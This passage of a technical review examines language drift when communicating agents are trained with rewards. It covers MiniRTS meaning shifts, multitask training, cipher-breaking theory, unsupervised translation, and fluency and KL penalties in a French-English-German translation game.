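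|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the executor, original game | 65.7% | 86.9% | 76.5% |
| Imitates humans, original game | 48.4% | 59.2% | 60.7% |
| Trained in variant D | 74.8% | 85.9% | 88.3% |
| Trained in variant E | 57.5% | 68.7% | 72.9% |
| Trained in variant F | 73.2% | 83.8% | 87.3% |

With the instructor that imitates humans, the multitask executor wins 60.7% of games and the single-task executor wins 48.4%. Much of that gap may reflect practice, because the multitask executor played three times as many games in total: as many in each of its three versions as the single-task executor played in one. Compared with a single-task executor that played the same total, its lead is 1.5 points with the imitating instructor and between 2.4 and 4.2 points with the other instructors.

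Win rates follow a similar pattern. When the imitating instructor replaces the one an executor trained with, the multitask executor's win rate falls by 16 points and the single-task executor's by 17, or by 28 after the longer training. But an instructor that imitates people also has a weaker strategy, so part of each fall comes from worse strategy rather than misunderstood words.

The executors kept some of the English word meanings. Before any reward training, the imitating pair won 30.3% of its games, and even the single-task executor won more than that with the imitating instructor. The multitask executor also used the orders it was given. In variant D, it won 88.3% of games with an instructor trained for that variant and 33.2% with an instructor that gave random orders.

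### Why "swordman" moved toward spearman

Some words changed meaning more than others. Jacob and colleagues single out "swordman", which the executor came to treat partly as an order for a spearman. They suggest this happened because spearmen are slightly stronger overall. An executor that accidentally misreads "swordman" as "spearman" would then win a little more often, and reward training would reinforce the mistake.

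They did not test this explanation, for example by making the two units equally strong. The attack strengths they list show no advantage for spearmen. Each unit attacks one type of opponent at 1.5 times normal strength and another at half strength, and a swordman beats a spearman. If spearmen are better overall, the reason must be something else, such as their other attributes or the mix of opponents.

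If the explanation is right, the new meaning earns more reward than the old one, unlike the swap in the two-message game, where the two meanings earn the same. The pair could then move away from English meanings even when both agents start out using them correctly.

A simple model shows how. Take the positions in which a spearman is the better choice. Let w be the probability that the instructor orders a swordman there, e the probability that the executor obeys, and δ the reward lost when it does. In all other cases the executor builds a spearman. The average loss is δwe, and the gradient flow is

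dw/dt = −δe and de/dt = −δw.

The pair can recover the lost reward in two ways. The instructor can learn to order spearmen, or the executor can learn to build spearmen when it receives an order for swordmen. Both happen at once, and w² − e² stays constant, where w is the probability that the instructor orders swordmen in these positions and e is the probability that the executor builds swordmen when ordered to. The smaller probability therefore reaches 0 first. If w starts at 0.9 and e at 0.8, the executor stops building swordmen while the instructor is still ordering them in 41% of these positions. The order for swordmen then means "build spearmen", and the pair can't gain any more reward by correcting it.

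In this model, a KL penalty that keeps the instructor close to human usage could make the change in meaning more likely. If the penalty holds w near 0.9, the instructor keeps ordering swordmen and the executor has to do all the adjusting. Using a reference model that is given the game state would not prevent this if people also order swordmen in those positions. Penalizing the executor for departing from what human executors did with the same order would directly oppose the change.

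### Training on several tasks

As a remedy, Jacob and colleagues propose giving one executor several instructors, each with a different task. In their theoretical version, a second task uses the same shapes and messages but swaps the correct buttons, so that blue is correct for the triangle and red for the square. If the executor misreads the messages in a way that suits one task, it then fails at the other.

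Let θ_I1 and θ_I2 be the probabilities that the two instructors send "push red" for the triangle and "push blue" for the square. English now requires θ_I1 to go to 1 and θ_I2 to go to 0. The gradient flow is

dθ_I1/dt = ½(θ_E − ½), dθ_I2/dt = −½(θ_E − ½) and dθ_E/dt = ½(θ_I1 − θ_I2).

If the instructors start out identical, their effects on the executor cancel at first. The executor's initial reading then moves the instructors apart in directions that match it, and their growing difference strengthens that reading. By Proposition 2, if the instructors start with the same parameter and the executor starts above ½, the executor never drifts, however badly the instructors begin. For example, when the executor starts at 0.7 and both instructors start at 0.2, the executor rises to 1, whereas with one task it fell to 0.

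The instructors need not start out identical. Solving the same equations for unequal starts shows that an executor that starts at 0.7 keeps the English meanings unless θ_I1 starts more than about 0.28 below θ_I2. But the proposition requires two equally weighted tasks with exactly opposite answers, and agents with one parameter each, built so that they always treat the two messages as opposites. Jacob and colleagues leave more general games to later work. The mirror map also applies to these equations, so an executor that starts at 0.3 ends with the two meanings fully swapped. Multitask training preserves the executor's initial reading, which is English only if pretraining made it so.

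The tasks in MiniRTS were the original game and two variants with different attack strengths. One variant, C, swaps the strengths of swordmen and spearmen, so it and the original game are close to the pair of opposite tasks in the theory. An executor that reads "swordman" as "spearman" would lose in variant C whatever it gained from those strengths in the original. This may be why the multitask executor's mismatches were a third lower, though Jacob and colleagues did not compare variant C with milder rule changes.

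The added tasks did not generally reduce performance. Multitask training gave a higher win rate than single-task training in three of the four versions of the game where Jacob and colleagues compared them, for the same number of games per version. The exception was variant H, where the win rate was 82.2% with single-task training and 79.4% with multitask training.

### Later tests with varied partners

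The closest later test appears to be *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language* (Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou, 2021), which varied the agents' partners instead of their tasks. It trained speakers and listeners on a game with ten pictures, using 5,000 human descriptions. It kept earlier versions of each agent and trained a listener to understand all the stored speakers and a speaker to be understood by all the stored listeners, so a private meaning that worked with one partner would often fail with another.

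Gupta and colleagues scored captions with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a caption shares with a human one. Speakers trained only on the human descriptions scored 24.2, and those trained with the growing population scored 29.3. Four other methods that also combined reward with the human descriptions scored between 25.4 and 28.4. These methods all had the same human data, so the data alone cannot explain the difference. BLEU does not test meaning directly, so they also had people play 1,000 games as listeners and 400 as speakers. Agents trained with the growing population came closest to the accuracy of two people playing together.

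Gupta and colleagues also trained the whole system five times from different random starts and paired speakers from one run with listeners from another. Accuracy hardly fell, whereas with an earlier method that used a fixed population, accuracy varied widely and agents did best with their own partners. This rules out conventions peculiar to one run, but the human descriptions used in every run probably contributed to the result, since they pull all the agents toward the same language. The experiment therefore does not show whether varied partners would preserve English without continued training on human examples.

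Instructors and executors now also appear in much larger language-model agents. *PilotRL* (2025) optimizes planning and execution jointly in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, compared with 2.4 million for the MiniRTS executor. *Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026) instead trains the executor with the planner frozen, then the planner with the executor frozen, which prevents the two from adapting to each other at the same time. But the executor has already learned from reward by the time the planner is trained, so the planner must use any meanings that changed in the first stage.

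## When word statistics are enough to fix meaning

The examples so far have mostly been swaps that leave sentences about as probable as before, but real language is less symmetrical. A speaker that swaps "dog" and "cat" in longer sentences will say that a cat barked at the postman. Even a language model trained only on text will give that sentence a low probability, so the fluency reward falls. If most swaps make most sentences less probable in this way, the statistics of text could fix what words mean after all. Codebreakers have long used the same kind of improbable text to recognize a wrong solution.

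### Breaking a substitution cipher

A substitution cipher replaces every letter of the alphabet with another, the same one each time. The table of replacements is the key, and there are 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10^26. A codebreaker who has only the encrypted text can in principle try each key and keep the one that produces the most probable English. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon worked out how much text this takes.

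A codebreaker who does not know the key faces log₂ 26! = 88.4 bits of uncertainty. Text reduces it because English is redundant, meaning that the surrounding letters make each letter partly predictable. A completely unpredictable letter would carry log₂ 26 = 4.7 bits. According to the textbook chapter *Shannon's Theory of Secrecy Systems*, an English letter carries only 1 to 1.5 bits, which leaves a redundancy of at least 3.2 bits per letter. So of the 2^(4.7N) strings of N letters, only about 2^(1.5N) look like English, and a wrong key produces one of these with a probability of about 2^(−3.2N). The expected number of wrong keys that still give plausible English is

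2^(88.4 − 3.2N).

For 20 letters that is about 22 million keys, and for 40 letters about 10^(−12). The number falls to 1 at 88.4/3.2 = 27.6 letters, the figure in Pommerening's *Theoretical Security*. This length is the unicity distance, beyond which there is usually only one solution.

Shannon's own estimate was about 27 letters. He assumed a redundancy of only about 2.3 bits per letter, but he also accounted for short messages using only part of the key, since they do not contain every letter. His estimate fit practical experience, in which 30 letters nearly always had a unique solution and 20 usually had several.

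Shannon also worked through a simpler cipher letter by letter. It shifts the whole alphabet by a fixed number of places, so it has only 26 keys. After four letters, the correct reading had a probability of 0.37 and a wrong one had 0.63. After the fifth letter, the correct reading was practically certain. The codebreaker needs only a good model of English, without any information about what each symbol stands for.

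### Word ciphers and translation without parallel text

Ravi and Knight (2011), in *Deciphering Foreign Language*, encrypted whole words instead of letters. They took 10,000 English sentences containing 3,397 different words, gave each word its own code number, and built a language model from 402,000 other English sentences. (A key for that many words holds about 35,000 bits, compared with 88 for the alphabet.) Their program then looked for the substitution probabilities θ that maximize

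Π_c Σ_e P(e) · P_θ(c|e),

where c runs over the coded sentences, e over the possible English originals, and P(e) is the language model's probability. These are the two factors of noisy-channel reranking. The second, P_θ, resembles a joint listener because the program has to learn it from scratch, with nothing to say which word a number stands for.

The best method recovered 82.5% of the words in running text. It recovered 80.0% with a simpler language model, and 60.1% with less than a tenth as much coded text. This is strong evidence that word statistics narrow down what words mean. But the program decoded "three families living here?" as "three brothers living here?", "after five" as "after thirty", and "a diploma that's good" as "a fence that's good". These are all acceptable English, and each wrong word occurs in much the same contexts as the right one. The language models used at most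 two preceding words. A current model would probably reject "after thirty", but there would be little basis for rejecting "brothers".

Translation is harder than this because a word can have several translations and word order changes. Ravi and Knight used the same approach on Spanish film subtitles, treating each numeral as its own translation. Their best BLEU score was 19.3, while a standard system trained on translated sentence pairs scored 63.6. The English and Spanish subtitles came from the same collection, so both described much the same things.

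Lample, Conneau and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only*, did better with neural networks. They started from a bilingual dictionary inferred from separate texts in the two languages. Methods for inferring such a dictionary represent each word as a vector that reflects the words it occurs with, then look for a simple transformation, such as a rotation, that aligns one language's vectors with the other's. With 15 million sentences in each language, the French-English dictionary was 84% accurate. The network then learned to repair scrambled sentences and to recover original sentences from its own rough translations of them.

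On English-to-French image captions, the system scored 27.48 BLEU after one round of training. It scored 25.29 without the pretrained word vectors, 25.44 without the training exercise of recovering sentences from translations, and 8.78 without either, about the same as translating word by word from the dictionary. Lample and colleagues call word alignment the most critical component, but the comparison does not isolate its effect because the version that scored 8.78 also lacked a training exercise. In *Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation* (2018), Lample, Ott and colleagues raised the English-French score on a news benchmark from the 2017 system's 15.05 to 28.1, but still relied on "careful initialization".

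The initial dictionary also came from word statistics, so it does not weaken the case that statistics can fix meaning. But training can fail to find the correct mapping from a poor start, even if that mapping has the highest likelihood. Agents pretrained on English begin with most of the alignment, an advantage over a program that has to discover it.

To decide when to stop training the 2017 system, the researchers translated sentences into the other language and back, then compared them with the originals. The results of this comparison had a correlation of 0.95 with translation quality. But the comparison cannot detect an error in which one direction swaps two words and the other swaps them back, as a speaker and joint listener can do in reference games. It probably worked because the dictionary had already ruled out most such errors.

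### What makes decipherment succeed in theory

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, asked when such methods are guaranteed to work. They hope to translate the calls of sperm whales, for which no parallel text exists. They consider a family of translators f, each of which turns different source texts x into different English texts, and choose the one that maximizes

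Σ log ρ(f(x)),

summed over the observed texts, where ρ is a model of plausible English.

This sum is also a fluency reward. The whale calls correspond to the targets of a reference game, and the translator corresponds to the speaker, which must send different messages for different targets to succeed. The theorems then describe when the speaker with the best fluency score uses English meanings.

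One of their two models consists of facts such as which animal eats which. Suppose the only English sentence that repeats a word is "sharks eat sharks", and the only Welsh one is "bwytaodd siarc siarc". Then "siarc" probably means "shark", and "eog", which occurs with it elsewhere, probably means "salmon". The fraction of sentences the chosen translator gets wrong is, up to a constant factor, at most

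log n / (α²d) + (1/α) · √( r log n / m ).

Here n is the number of things English has words for, r is the number the source language has words for, and d is the average number of facts about each thing. α, which is between 0 and 1, measures how closely the two languages' facts agree, and m is the number of source sentences. More sentences shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged. If two animals eat the same things and have the same predators, no amount of text about eating can show which name belongs to which animal, though more facts about each animal could.

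The other model assumes no structure, only that a random fraction α of sentences is nonsense in both languages. The bound on the error is then, again up to a constant factor,

ln |Θ| / ( α · min(m, |T|) ),

where |Θ| is the number of translators under consideration and |T| the number of different messages in the source language. If any message can take on any meaning, |Θ| is the factorial of |T|. The bound then exceeds 1 for more than a handful of messages, so it guarantees nothing.

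Word statistics can fix meaning more easily if agents can only swap words for one another. With a vocabulary of 100 words, ln |Θ| is then 364. If half of all sentences are nonsense, the exact version of the theorem guarantees an error below 10% with 99% confidence once the language has about 700,000 different messages. The real requirement may be much lower, since the constants in the proof are generous, but the MiniRTS instructor's 500 orders fall far short of it. Goldwasser and colleagues tested their theorems only on randomly generated artificial languages.

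### What a swap costs in a game

Suppose, using invented numbers, that "dog" and "child" are equally common but "barks" is 100 times likelier after "dog" than after "child". A speaker that has swapped the two nouns describes a barking dog as "the child barks", which lowers the log-probability of the message by log 100 = 4.6 nats. At β = 0.1, this reduces the reward by 0.46, a large amount when a correct guess gives a reward of 1. People use the names "Anna" and "Emma" in almost the same sentences. If the probabilities differ by 2%, swapping the names lowers the log-probability by only 0.02 nats per message, which reduces the reward by 0.002.

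Such a small difference is still useful to a codebreaker because it adds up across messages. Over 500 messages, 0.02 nats per message becomes 10 nats, or odds of about 22,000 to 1. The penalty, however, is averaged over messages, so it stays at 0.002 however many the agents exchange. Success at decipherment therefore overstates how strongly a penalty based on the same language model would keep agents to English.

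Agents can also avoid the larger cost without giving up the swap:

| Words exchanged | Message for a dog | Cost in nats | Reward lost at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" and "child" | "the child barks" | 4.6 | 0.46 |
| "dog" and "child" | "the child is outside" | 0 | 0 |
| "dog" and "child", "barks" and "laughs" | "the child laughs" | about 0 | about 0 |

In the second row, the speaker leaves out the word that would reveal the swap. It can do this whenever the listener can identify the target without knowing about the barking. Short messages, such as "create spearman", may contain no such word anyway. A penalty can therefore change what the agents talk about without correcting the swapped meanings.

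In the third row, the agents swap a whole cluster of words. They may then have to swap "kennel" and "cradle" too, and so on through the vocabulary. Goldwasser and colleagues expect a bad translator to get caught eventually in such a "web of deceit". In their example, scored with GPT-3, a translator turns "reef" into "ocean basin" and the next paragraph mentions sea turtles. The text has a probability of about 10^(−22) with "reef" throughout, and about 10^(−26) if only the first paragraph is wrong. If the translator writes "basin" in both paragraphs, the probability rises only to about 10^(−25), presumably because sea turtles do not live in deep ocean basins. This recovers about 2.3 of the 9.2 nats lost, although the texts differ in a few other words too. Agents in a game with a small vocabulary have fewer connected words to coordinate.

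The penalty for a swap also depends on how often each combination appears in the game. If barking children appear as often as barking dogs, the speaker loses 4.6 nats on each barking dog and gains 4.6 on each barking child, which it now describes as "the dog barks", so the average penalty is zero. The average penalty is also zero in artificial games that combine every colour with every shape equally often, even if the language model assigns much higher probability to some combinations.

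### Symmetries that no amount of data can break

Some swaps incur no likelihood penalty. Shannon proved that a codebreaker learns nothing about the key, however long the text, if switching between any two keys always turns a message into an equally probable one. One example is an artificial language whose letters are independent and equally common.

*Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space* (Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen, 2020) proves a similar result for CycleGAN, a method that learns to translate between two kinds of images without matched pairs. One network, G, turns images of the first kind into the second, and another, F, turns them back. Training requires the outputs to have the right overall distribution and the round trip to return the original image.

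Let φ be a symmetry of the first distribution, meaning a reversible map that rearranges the images without changing their probabilities. If G and F solve the problem perfectly, then applying φ before G and undoing it after F gives another perfect solution, because the outputs have the same distribution and the round trip still returns the original. Moriakov and colleagues also proved the converse, that any two perfect solutions differ by exactly one such symmetry. Matching distributions therefore determines the mapping only up to these symmetries. Two items with equal probability are enough to create a symmetry, because swapping them leaves the distribution unchanged.

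To find out whether networks learn such symmetries, Moriakov and colleagues trained CycleGAN to translate handwritten digits into handwritten digits. The natural solution was to leave each digit unchanged, but the networks learned to permute the digits, for example by swapping 2s and 6s.

In another test on brain scans, the researchers flipped the network's output left to right. The training loss rose only from 0.83 to 1.01, though a measure of similarity to the correct scan fell from 23.8 to 15.4 decibels. When they added a term that penalizes differences between input and output, flipping raised the loss from 0.46 to 2.31. The added term works somewhat like a conditional reference model, since it depends on which output goes with which input.

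Exact symmetries are probably rare in ordinary language, because few sentences are equally probable. But when two words are nearly symmetric, as "Anna" and "Emma" are, swapping them incurs almost no likelihood penalty, and a small task reward can outweigh it.

### Putnam's permutation and the debate over form

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that even a complete set of true sentences would not determine what words refer to. We can choose any permutation s of all the things in the world and reinterpret every name and predicate so that it applies to s(x) wherever it used to apply to x. "Rex is a dog" used to be true if Rex was one of the dogs. Now it is true if s(Rex) is one of the things that s maps the dogs to, which is the same condition. Every other sentence also keeps its truth value because the same permutation applies to every word, like a cluster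 swap that covers the whole language.

One reply is that "dog" refers to dogs because dogs cause people to use the word. Putnam answered that the word "cause" can be reinterpreted too. David Lewis, in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), objected that a constraint on reference has to hold in fact, whatever the words describing it mean. He proposed that words refer, where possible, to natural classes of things instead of arbitrary collections.

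Both replies have counterparts in agent training. A fixed listener ties words to things through its actions, whether or not any text describes the connection. Natural classes correspond to the simple mappings that networks learn most easily, but these include a mapping that swaps dogs and cats.

Bender and Koller (2020) made a related claim about language models in *Climbing towards NLU*, that a system trained only on form "has a priori no way to learn meaning". Piantadosi and Hill (2022) replied in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, which models can learn from text. Even if they are right, meanings can drift, because "dog", "bark" and "kennel" can keep their relations to each other while all three come to refer to the wrong things.

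Decipherment recovers the meaning of unknown symbols from form alone, by matching them to English words that people already understand. An agent that sees its targets could in principle do something similar, by matching how things occur together in the game with how words occur together in text.

### Conditions for a penalty to fix reference

A penalty from a text-only model could prevent swapped meanings if the following conditions all held:

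- Things must occur in the game, alone and together, roughly as they do in the text the reference model learned from.
- Every exchange of words open to the agents, including exchanges of whole clusters, must make some messages clearly less probable. The task must also require the words that reveal the swap, or the speaker can leave them out.
- The agents must reuse words consistently across many messages. If they can give each message a separate meaning, the surrounding words no longer constrain what any one word refers to.
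- The penalty must outweigh the reward for using words as the listener currently understands them. For "the child barks", this requires β above 1/4.6, or 0.22, if understanding adds 1 to the reward.

The last condition can't realistically be met for words that people use alike. For "Anna" and "Emma", β would have to exceed 50. Telling two equally likely targets apart would then gain the speaker half a point of reward but incur a penalty of about 35 points, so the speaker would do better to ignore the target.

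Pragmatic drift could still occur even if all four conditions held. Of the games discussed so far, the French-English-German translation game comes closest to meeting the four conditions, because its messages are full sentences about ordinary subjects.

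## Experiments that add a fluency reward or a KL penalty to training

Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, added a KL penalty to a reference game and warned that it might not preserve word meanings, but they did not test this. Later experiments measured parts of the problem, most thoroughly in Lee and colleagues' translation game, where every message has a human English translation.

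### A KL penalty for agents that start without English

In Havrylov and Titov's game, the speaker sees one photograph and the listener must find it among 128. Both agents start as untrained networks and work out their own use for a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The researchers used the straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimator instead of policy gradient, which let them pass the listener's gradient back through the speaker's choice of words. The reference model learned only from the captions of half the training photographs, and the agents played with the other half.

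Without the penalty, the listener found the right photograph 95.65% of the time. With the penalty it succeeded 52.51% of the time, while guessing would succeed in 0.8% of games. Some loss is to be expected, because reliably identifying one photograph among 128 adds about log 128 = 4.9 nats to the penalty. For comparison, a listener trained on human captions also scored 52.51%. (Agreement to two decimals over more than 40,000 test photographs is unlikely, so one of the figures may be a slip.)

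The penalty did make the messages more like English in one respect. Havrylov and Titov deleted each word of a message in turn and recorded the largest fall in the probability the listener gave to the target. This largest fall averaged 0.193 without the penalty, 0.258 with it and 0.287 for human captions. English concentrates information in nouns and adjectives, and the penalized messages moved toward that pattern.

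This measure shows how much depends on a word but not what the word refers to. Havrylov and Titov call the penalty "a weak form of grounding" and say that "red", for example, may come to refer to blue. They could have tested this by pairing the penalized speaker with the listener that had learned from human captions, but they do not report doing so. Their agents had no English meanings to lose, so the experiment bears on whether a penalty can create such meanings, not whether it preserves them. The conditions were fairly favourable because the captions and the game's photographs came from the same collection, so things appeared about as often in the captions as in the photographs.

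As a remedy, Havrylov and Titov trained the speaker to caption photographs as well as to play the game. They used a quarter of the training photographs, paired with human captions, for captioning and the rest for the game. The speaker's captions matched human ones as well as those of a speaker that never played the game, with a BLEU score of 0.195 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for both. The game-playing speaker's captions were about one word longer on average. BLEU therefore showed no drift from human usage due to the game, but Havrylov and Titov do not report how often these agents won.

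### A language-model prior in a text autoencoder

*SEQ3* (Baziotis et al., 2019) uses the same kind of penalty in a system that shortens sentences. One network reads the first sentence of a news article and writes a shorter one, and another tries to reconstruct the original from the short version. These networks correspond to a speaker and a joint listener. A language model trained on the news sentences supplies a KL penalty on each word of the short version. A separate topic loss averages the word vectors of each version, giving more weight to the original's rarer words, and penalizes the angle between the two averages.

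The researchers removed each term in turn and compared the output with human headlines. ROUGE-1 measures overlap in single words, and ROUGE-2 measures overlap in pairs of adjacent words.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| All terms | 25.39 | 8.21 |
| Without the language model | 24.48 | 6.68 |
| Without the topic loss | 3.89 | 0.1 |
| First eight words of the article | 21.86 | 7.66 |

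Removing the language model lowered the overlap in single words by 4% and in word pairs by 19%, so it contributed mainly to word order. Baziotis and colleagues conclude that the topic loss determines which words appear and the language model determines how they appear.

The very low scores without the topic loss are harder to interpret. Training failed to converge, which the researchers attribute to the randomness of early training. Two networks that had settled on a successful private code would also score close to zero against human headlines, but there is no sign that these two had settled on any code. The ablation does show that reconstruction and a language model together were not enough to produce usable summaries, and that the system also needed a term comparing the message with the text it described.

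### Translation through English

Lee and colleagues first trained two agents, each a small recurrent network with one layer of 256 units, on translated TED talks. They then trained the agents with rewards on Multi30k, a set of 30,000 photographs captioned in several languages. The speaker translated each French caption into English, and the listener, trained jointly with it, translated the speaker's message into German. Neither agent saw the human English captions during this stage, so the researchers could use them to measure drift.

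Training did not reward the speaker for ending a sentence, and it tended to repeat one word, so the researchers cut each message off at the length of the French original.

The table gives BLEU scores for the English message and the German result, with standard deviations over three runs in brackets. WikiText103 is a collection of Wikipedia articles, and MS COCO and Flickr30k are collections of photo captions. Some agents received an image reward, which measures how well the English message fits the photograph.

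| Training after the TED talks | Language model's text | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Listener only, speaker frozen | | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Task reward | | 12.38 (0.67) | 24.51 (1.48) |
| Task and image rewards | | 14.20 (1.58) | 26.23 (1.08) |
| Task and fluency rewards | WikiText103 | 21.63 (1.25) | 26.88 (0.12) |
| Task and fluency rewards | MS COCO | 25.05 (1.40) | 27.66 (0.34) |
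| Task and fluency rewards | Flickr30k | 24.85 (1.14) | 27.60 (0.27) |
| Task and fluency rewards | All three | 23.60 (1.05) | 27.67 (0.39) |
| Task, fluency and image rewards | WikiText103 | 23.65 (1.91) | 27.87 (0.15) |
| Task, fluency and image rewards | MS COCO | 26.24 (0.28) | 27.86 (0.24) |
| Task, fluency and image rewards | Flickr30k | 25.99 (1.62) | 27.82 (0.41) |
| Task, fluency and image rewards | All three | 24.75 (0.40) | 28.08 (0.73) |

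With the task reward alone, the German score rose by 8.2 points while the English score fell by 14.8. Training only the listener raised the German score by 6.1 points, so most of the improvement did not require any change in the English.

A fluency reward from the Wikipedia model recovered 9.3 of the 14.8 points lost in English, and German improved too. Rewards from language models trained on captions worked better, and adding Wikipedia text to the captions did not improve English further. Giving the fluency reward after each word instead of once per sentence worked less well, and the researchers suspect this was because the speaker optimized the frequent fluency reward at the expense of the task.

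So a fluency reward reduces drift substantially by this measure. In the training curves, however, agents with the fluency reward but no image reward had slightly lower language-model loss than agents with both, meaning their English was more probable. It was also further from the human translations, so choosing between the two groups by fluency would have favored the one that had drifted more.

### Which words the fluency reward restored

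Lee and colleagues also used the TED talks to check how often the speaker produced a word of a given type when that word was in the human translation.

| Type of word | Task reward | With fluency reward | With fluency and image rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stops | 22% | 55% | 62% |
| "To" | 36% | 84% | 88% |
| Determiners, such as "the" | 57% | 72% | 74% |
| Nouns | 38% | 39% | 43% |
| Verbs | 17% | 18% | 26% |
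| Adjectives | 32% | 21% | 33% |
| Adverbs | 26% | 25% | 29% |

The fluency reward brought back function words, which hold a sentence together. It made almost no difference to nouns, verbs and adverbs, and the speaker produced fewer of the right adjectives than before. This is the clearest evidence in the study that an agent's English can improve without preserving meaning any better, because the words for objects, actions and qualities mostly did not recover.

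The fluency reward may have led the speaker to drop adjectives, because every additional word lowers a sentence's log-probability and an adjective is usually the easiest word to leave out. In one example, the human translation describes an old man wearing a black jacket, but the speaker trained with the fluency reward wrote "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", omitting "black".

These percentages count only exact matches, so "kid" for "child" is a miss. Lee and colleagues do not report the speaker's figures from before reward training, so the table does not show how many of the missing nouns and verbs reward training had removed. They also do not report variation between runs, so a difference of one or two points could be noise, but the changes for function words are far larger.

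Word frequencies show a similar pattern. With the task reward alone, the speaker used the most common English words much less than people do, possibly because these words do little to distinguish one caption from another. Adding the fluency reward made the speaker overuse them, as expected from an objective that favours a few very probable sentences. With the image reward added, word frequencies were closest to those before reward training.

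Repetition followed a similar pattern. The share of distinct words in a sentence was 65% with the task reward, 78% with the fluency reward and 84% with both additional rewards, compared with 91% in human captions.

### "Punk" for "child"

One of the trained models came to use "punk" as its English word for a child. The development set has 35 captions whose human translation contains "child", and the model wrote "punk" for 15 of them. For a French caption describing a child sitting on a rock, the model wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the listener turned this into the correct German sentence, with "Kind" for the child and "Felsen" for the rock. Here "broken" also seems to have replaced "rock".

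The new meaning must have arisen during reward training, since "punk" never went with "child" in the training data. Lee and colleagues report that such changes occurred with the task reward alone and, to a lesser extent, when the fluency reward was added. They found none when the image reward was added as well. They do not state which kind of training produced the "punk" model, though its repeated words resemble the messages of agents trained with only the task reward.

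Here "punk" replaced "child", but there is no sign that "child" had come to mean a punk, so the two words were not exchanged. A fluency reward is more likely to prevent such a replacement than an exchange of "dog" and "cat", because "punk" is a much rarer word than "child" and using it for every child lowers the average probability of the messages. That may be why there were fewer cases with the fluency reward. However, Lee and colleagues give no counts for other words, and someone reading through examples could miss a less conspicuous change, such as "coat" for "jacket".

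### What BLEU can show about reference

The BLEU scores of the English messages carry some information about reference. BLEU compares each message with a human translation of the same French sentence, so a speaker that writes "punk" for a child loses points, whereas a language model scores the message without using the French. But BLEU penalizes every departure from the human wording, whatever the reason.

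Take the human translation "a child sitting on a rock formation" and three messages that each differ from it by one word. BLEU combines the shares of single words, pairs, triples and sequences of four that also occur in the human sentence, and it lowers the score of messages that are too short. Applied to single sentences, this gives:

| Message | BLEU |
|---|---|
| a punk sitting on a rock formation | 64 |
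| a kid sitting on a rock formation | 64 |
| a child sitting on rock formation | 51 |

The first message changes the referent and the second uses a synonym, but they get the same score. The third leaves out one article and scores lower than both.

A change in one word's meaning barely affects the BLEU score over a whole test set. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), which uses the same game, gives the size of the development set as 1,013 captions. With about 13 words per caption, the 15 cases of "punk" are roughly one word in 900, and replacing them all with "child" would raise BLEU by well under one point. Unless a great many words are affected, such changes can therefore account for only a small part of the 14.8 points lost in English. A speaker could regain nearly all of those points while still using several common nouns for the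 wrong things.

Message length has a large effect of its own. When Lu and colleagues trained agents on the task alone, English BLEU was 14.5 without a limit on length and 23.41 with one. The difference of 8.9 points is about as large as the gain that Lee and colleagues obtained from the Wikipedia fluency reward. (Their own comparison is not affected, because they limited the length in every condition.)

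The language model's training text also affects BLEU. Using a model trained on captions can move the speaker's output toward typical caption wording, which raises BLEU even if no meaning has been preserved. The speaker had learned its English from TED talks, which do not sound much like captions, so this effect may explain part of the gap between 21.63 with the Wikipedia model and about 25 with the caption models.

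### Adding the photograph

The image reward uses an image-retrieval model, trained beforehand on captioned photographs and then frozen. For a message m and the photograph that belongs to the French caption, the speaker's full reward is

log p_B(German | m) + β_LM log p_LM(m) + β_G log p_G(photograph | m),

where p_B is the listener's probability for the correct German caption and p_G measures how well the message picks out the photograph. The agents themselves never see the photograph. The retrieval model works as a second listener, and a fixed one, so the last term falls if the speaker starts to call dogs "cat".

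With the Wikipedia language model, the image reward raised English BLEU from 21.63 to 23.65. With the other language models, it added 1.1 to 1.2 points. Each of the four gains is 1.0 to 1.8 times its standard error, because there were three runs per condition. But all four are positive, and if the runs were independent, their average of 1.4 points is 2.7 times its standard error. Lee and colleagues also report a significance test with p below 0.02 in every case. The test compares sentences from one run per condition, so it shows that those models differ but is weaker evidence about how new runs would turn out.

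Part of the gain may come from the retrieval model passing on the style of the Flickr30k captions it was trained on, rather than from the photographs. That would fit the larger gain with the Wikipedia model, which had not been trained on captions. But caption style less easily explains the 1.14-point gain with a language model trained on Flickr30k itself, or the higher shares of correct nouns, verbs and adjectives.

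Without a fluency reward, the image reward raised English BLEU only from 12.38 to 14.20. Lee and colleagues attribute the small gain to BLEU, which mainly measures the surface form of a sentence. A message can identify a photograph with the right nouns in any order, but this adds little to its BLEU score. Lee and colleagues do not report how many nouns and verbs were correct in this condition, which would have tested the image reward more directly.

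An image reward is a limited way to keep the meanings of words from changing. It needs a photograph for every message and a retrieval model that can already match English text to photographs. It also can't distinguish words for things that look alike, or check meanings that a photograph doesn't show, such as the difference between "is leaving" and "has just arrived".

### The KL penalty in the same game

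For comparison, Lu and colleagues added a fluency reward and a KL penalty to the translation game. Both used a language model that was trained on English captions and did not see the French sentence. The fluency reward improved both German and English compared with training on the task alone, but the KL penalty made both worse than no penalty. They show results for a weight of 0.1 and report that other weights did no better.

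Lu and colleagues blame the entropy term, the part of the KL penalty that rewards variety. But in theory the best speaker under a KL penalty is still fluent, so if the penalty gives a worse result than no penalty, it is probably because training failed to find that speaker rather than because the objective is flawed. With thousands of possible words at each step, a speaker can easily increase variety by choosing words at random.

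They also point out that reversing the divergence gives a familiar method. If q is the distribution of human messages,

KL(q ‖ π) = −H(q) − E_q[log π].

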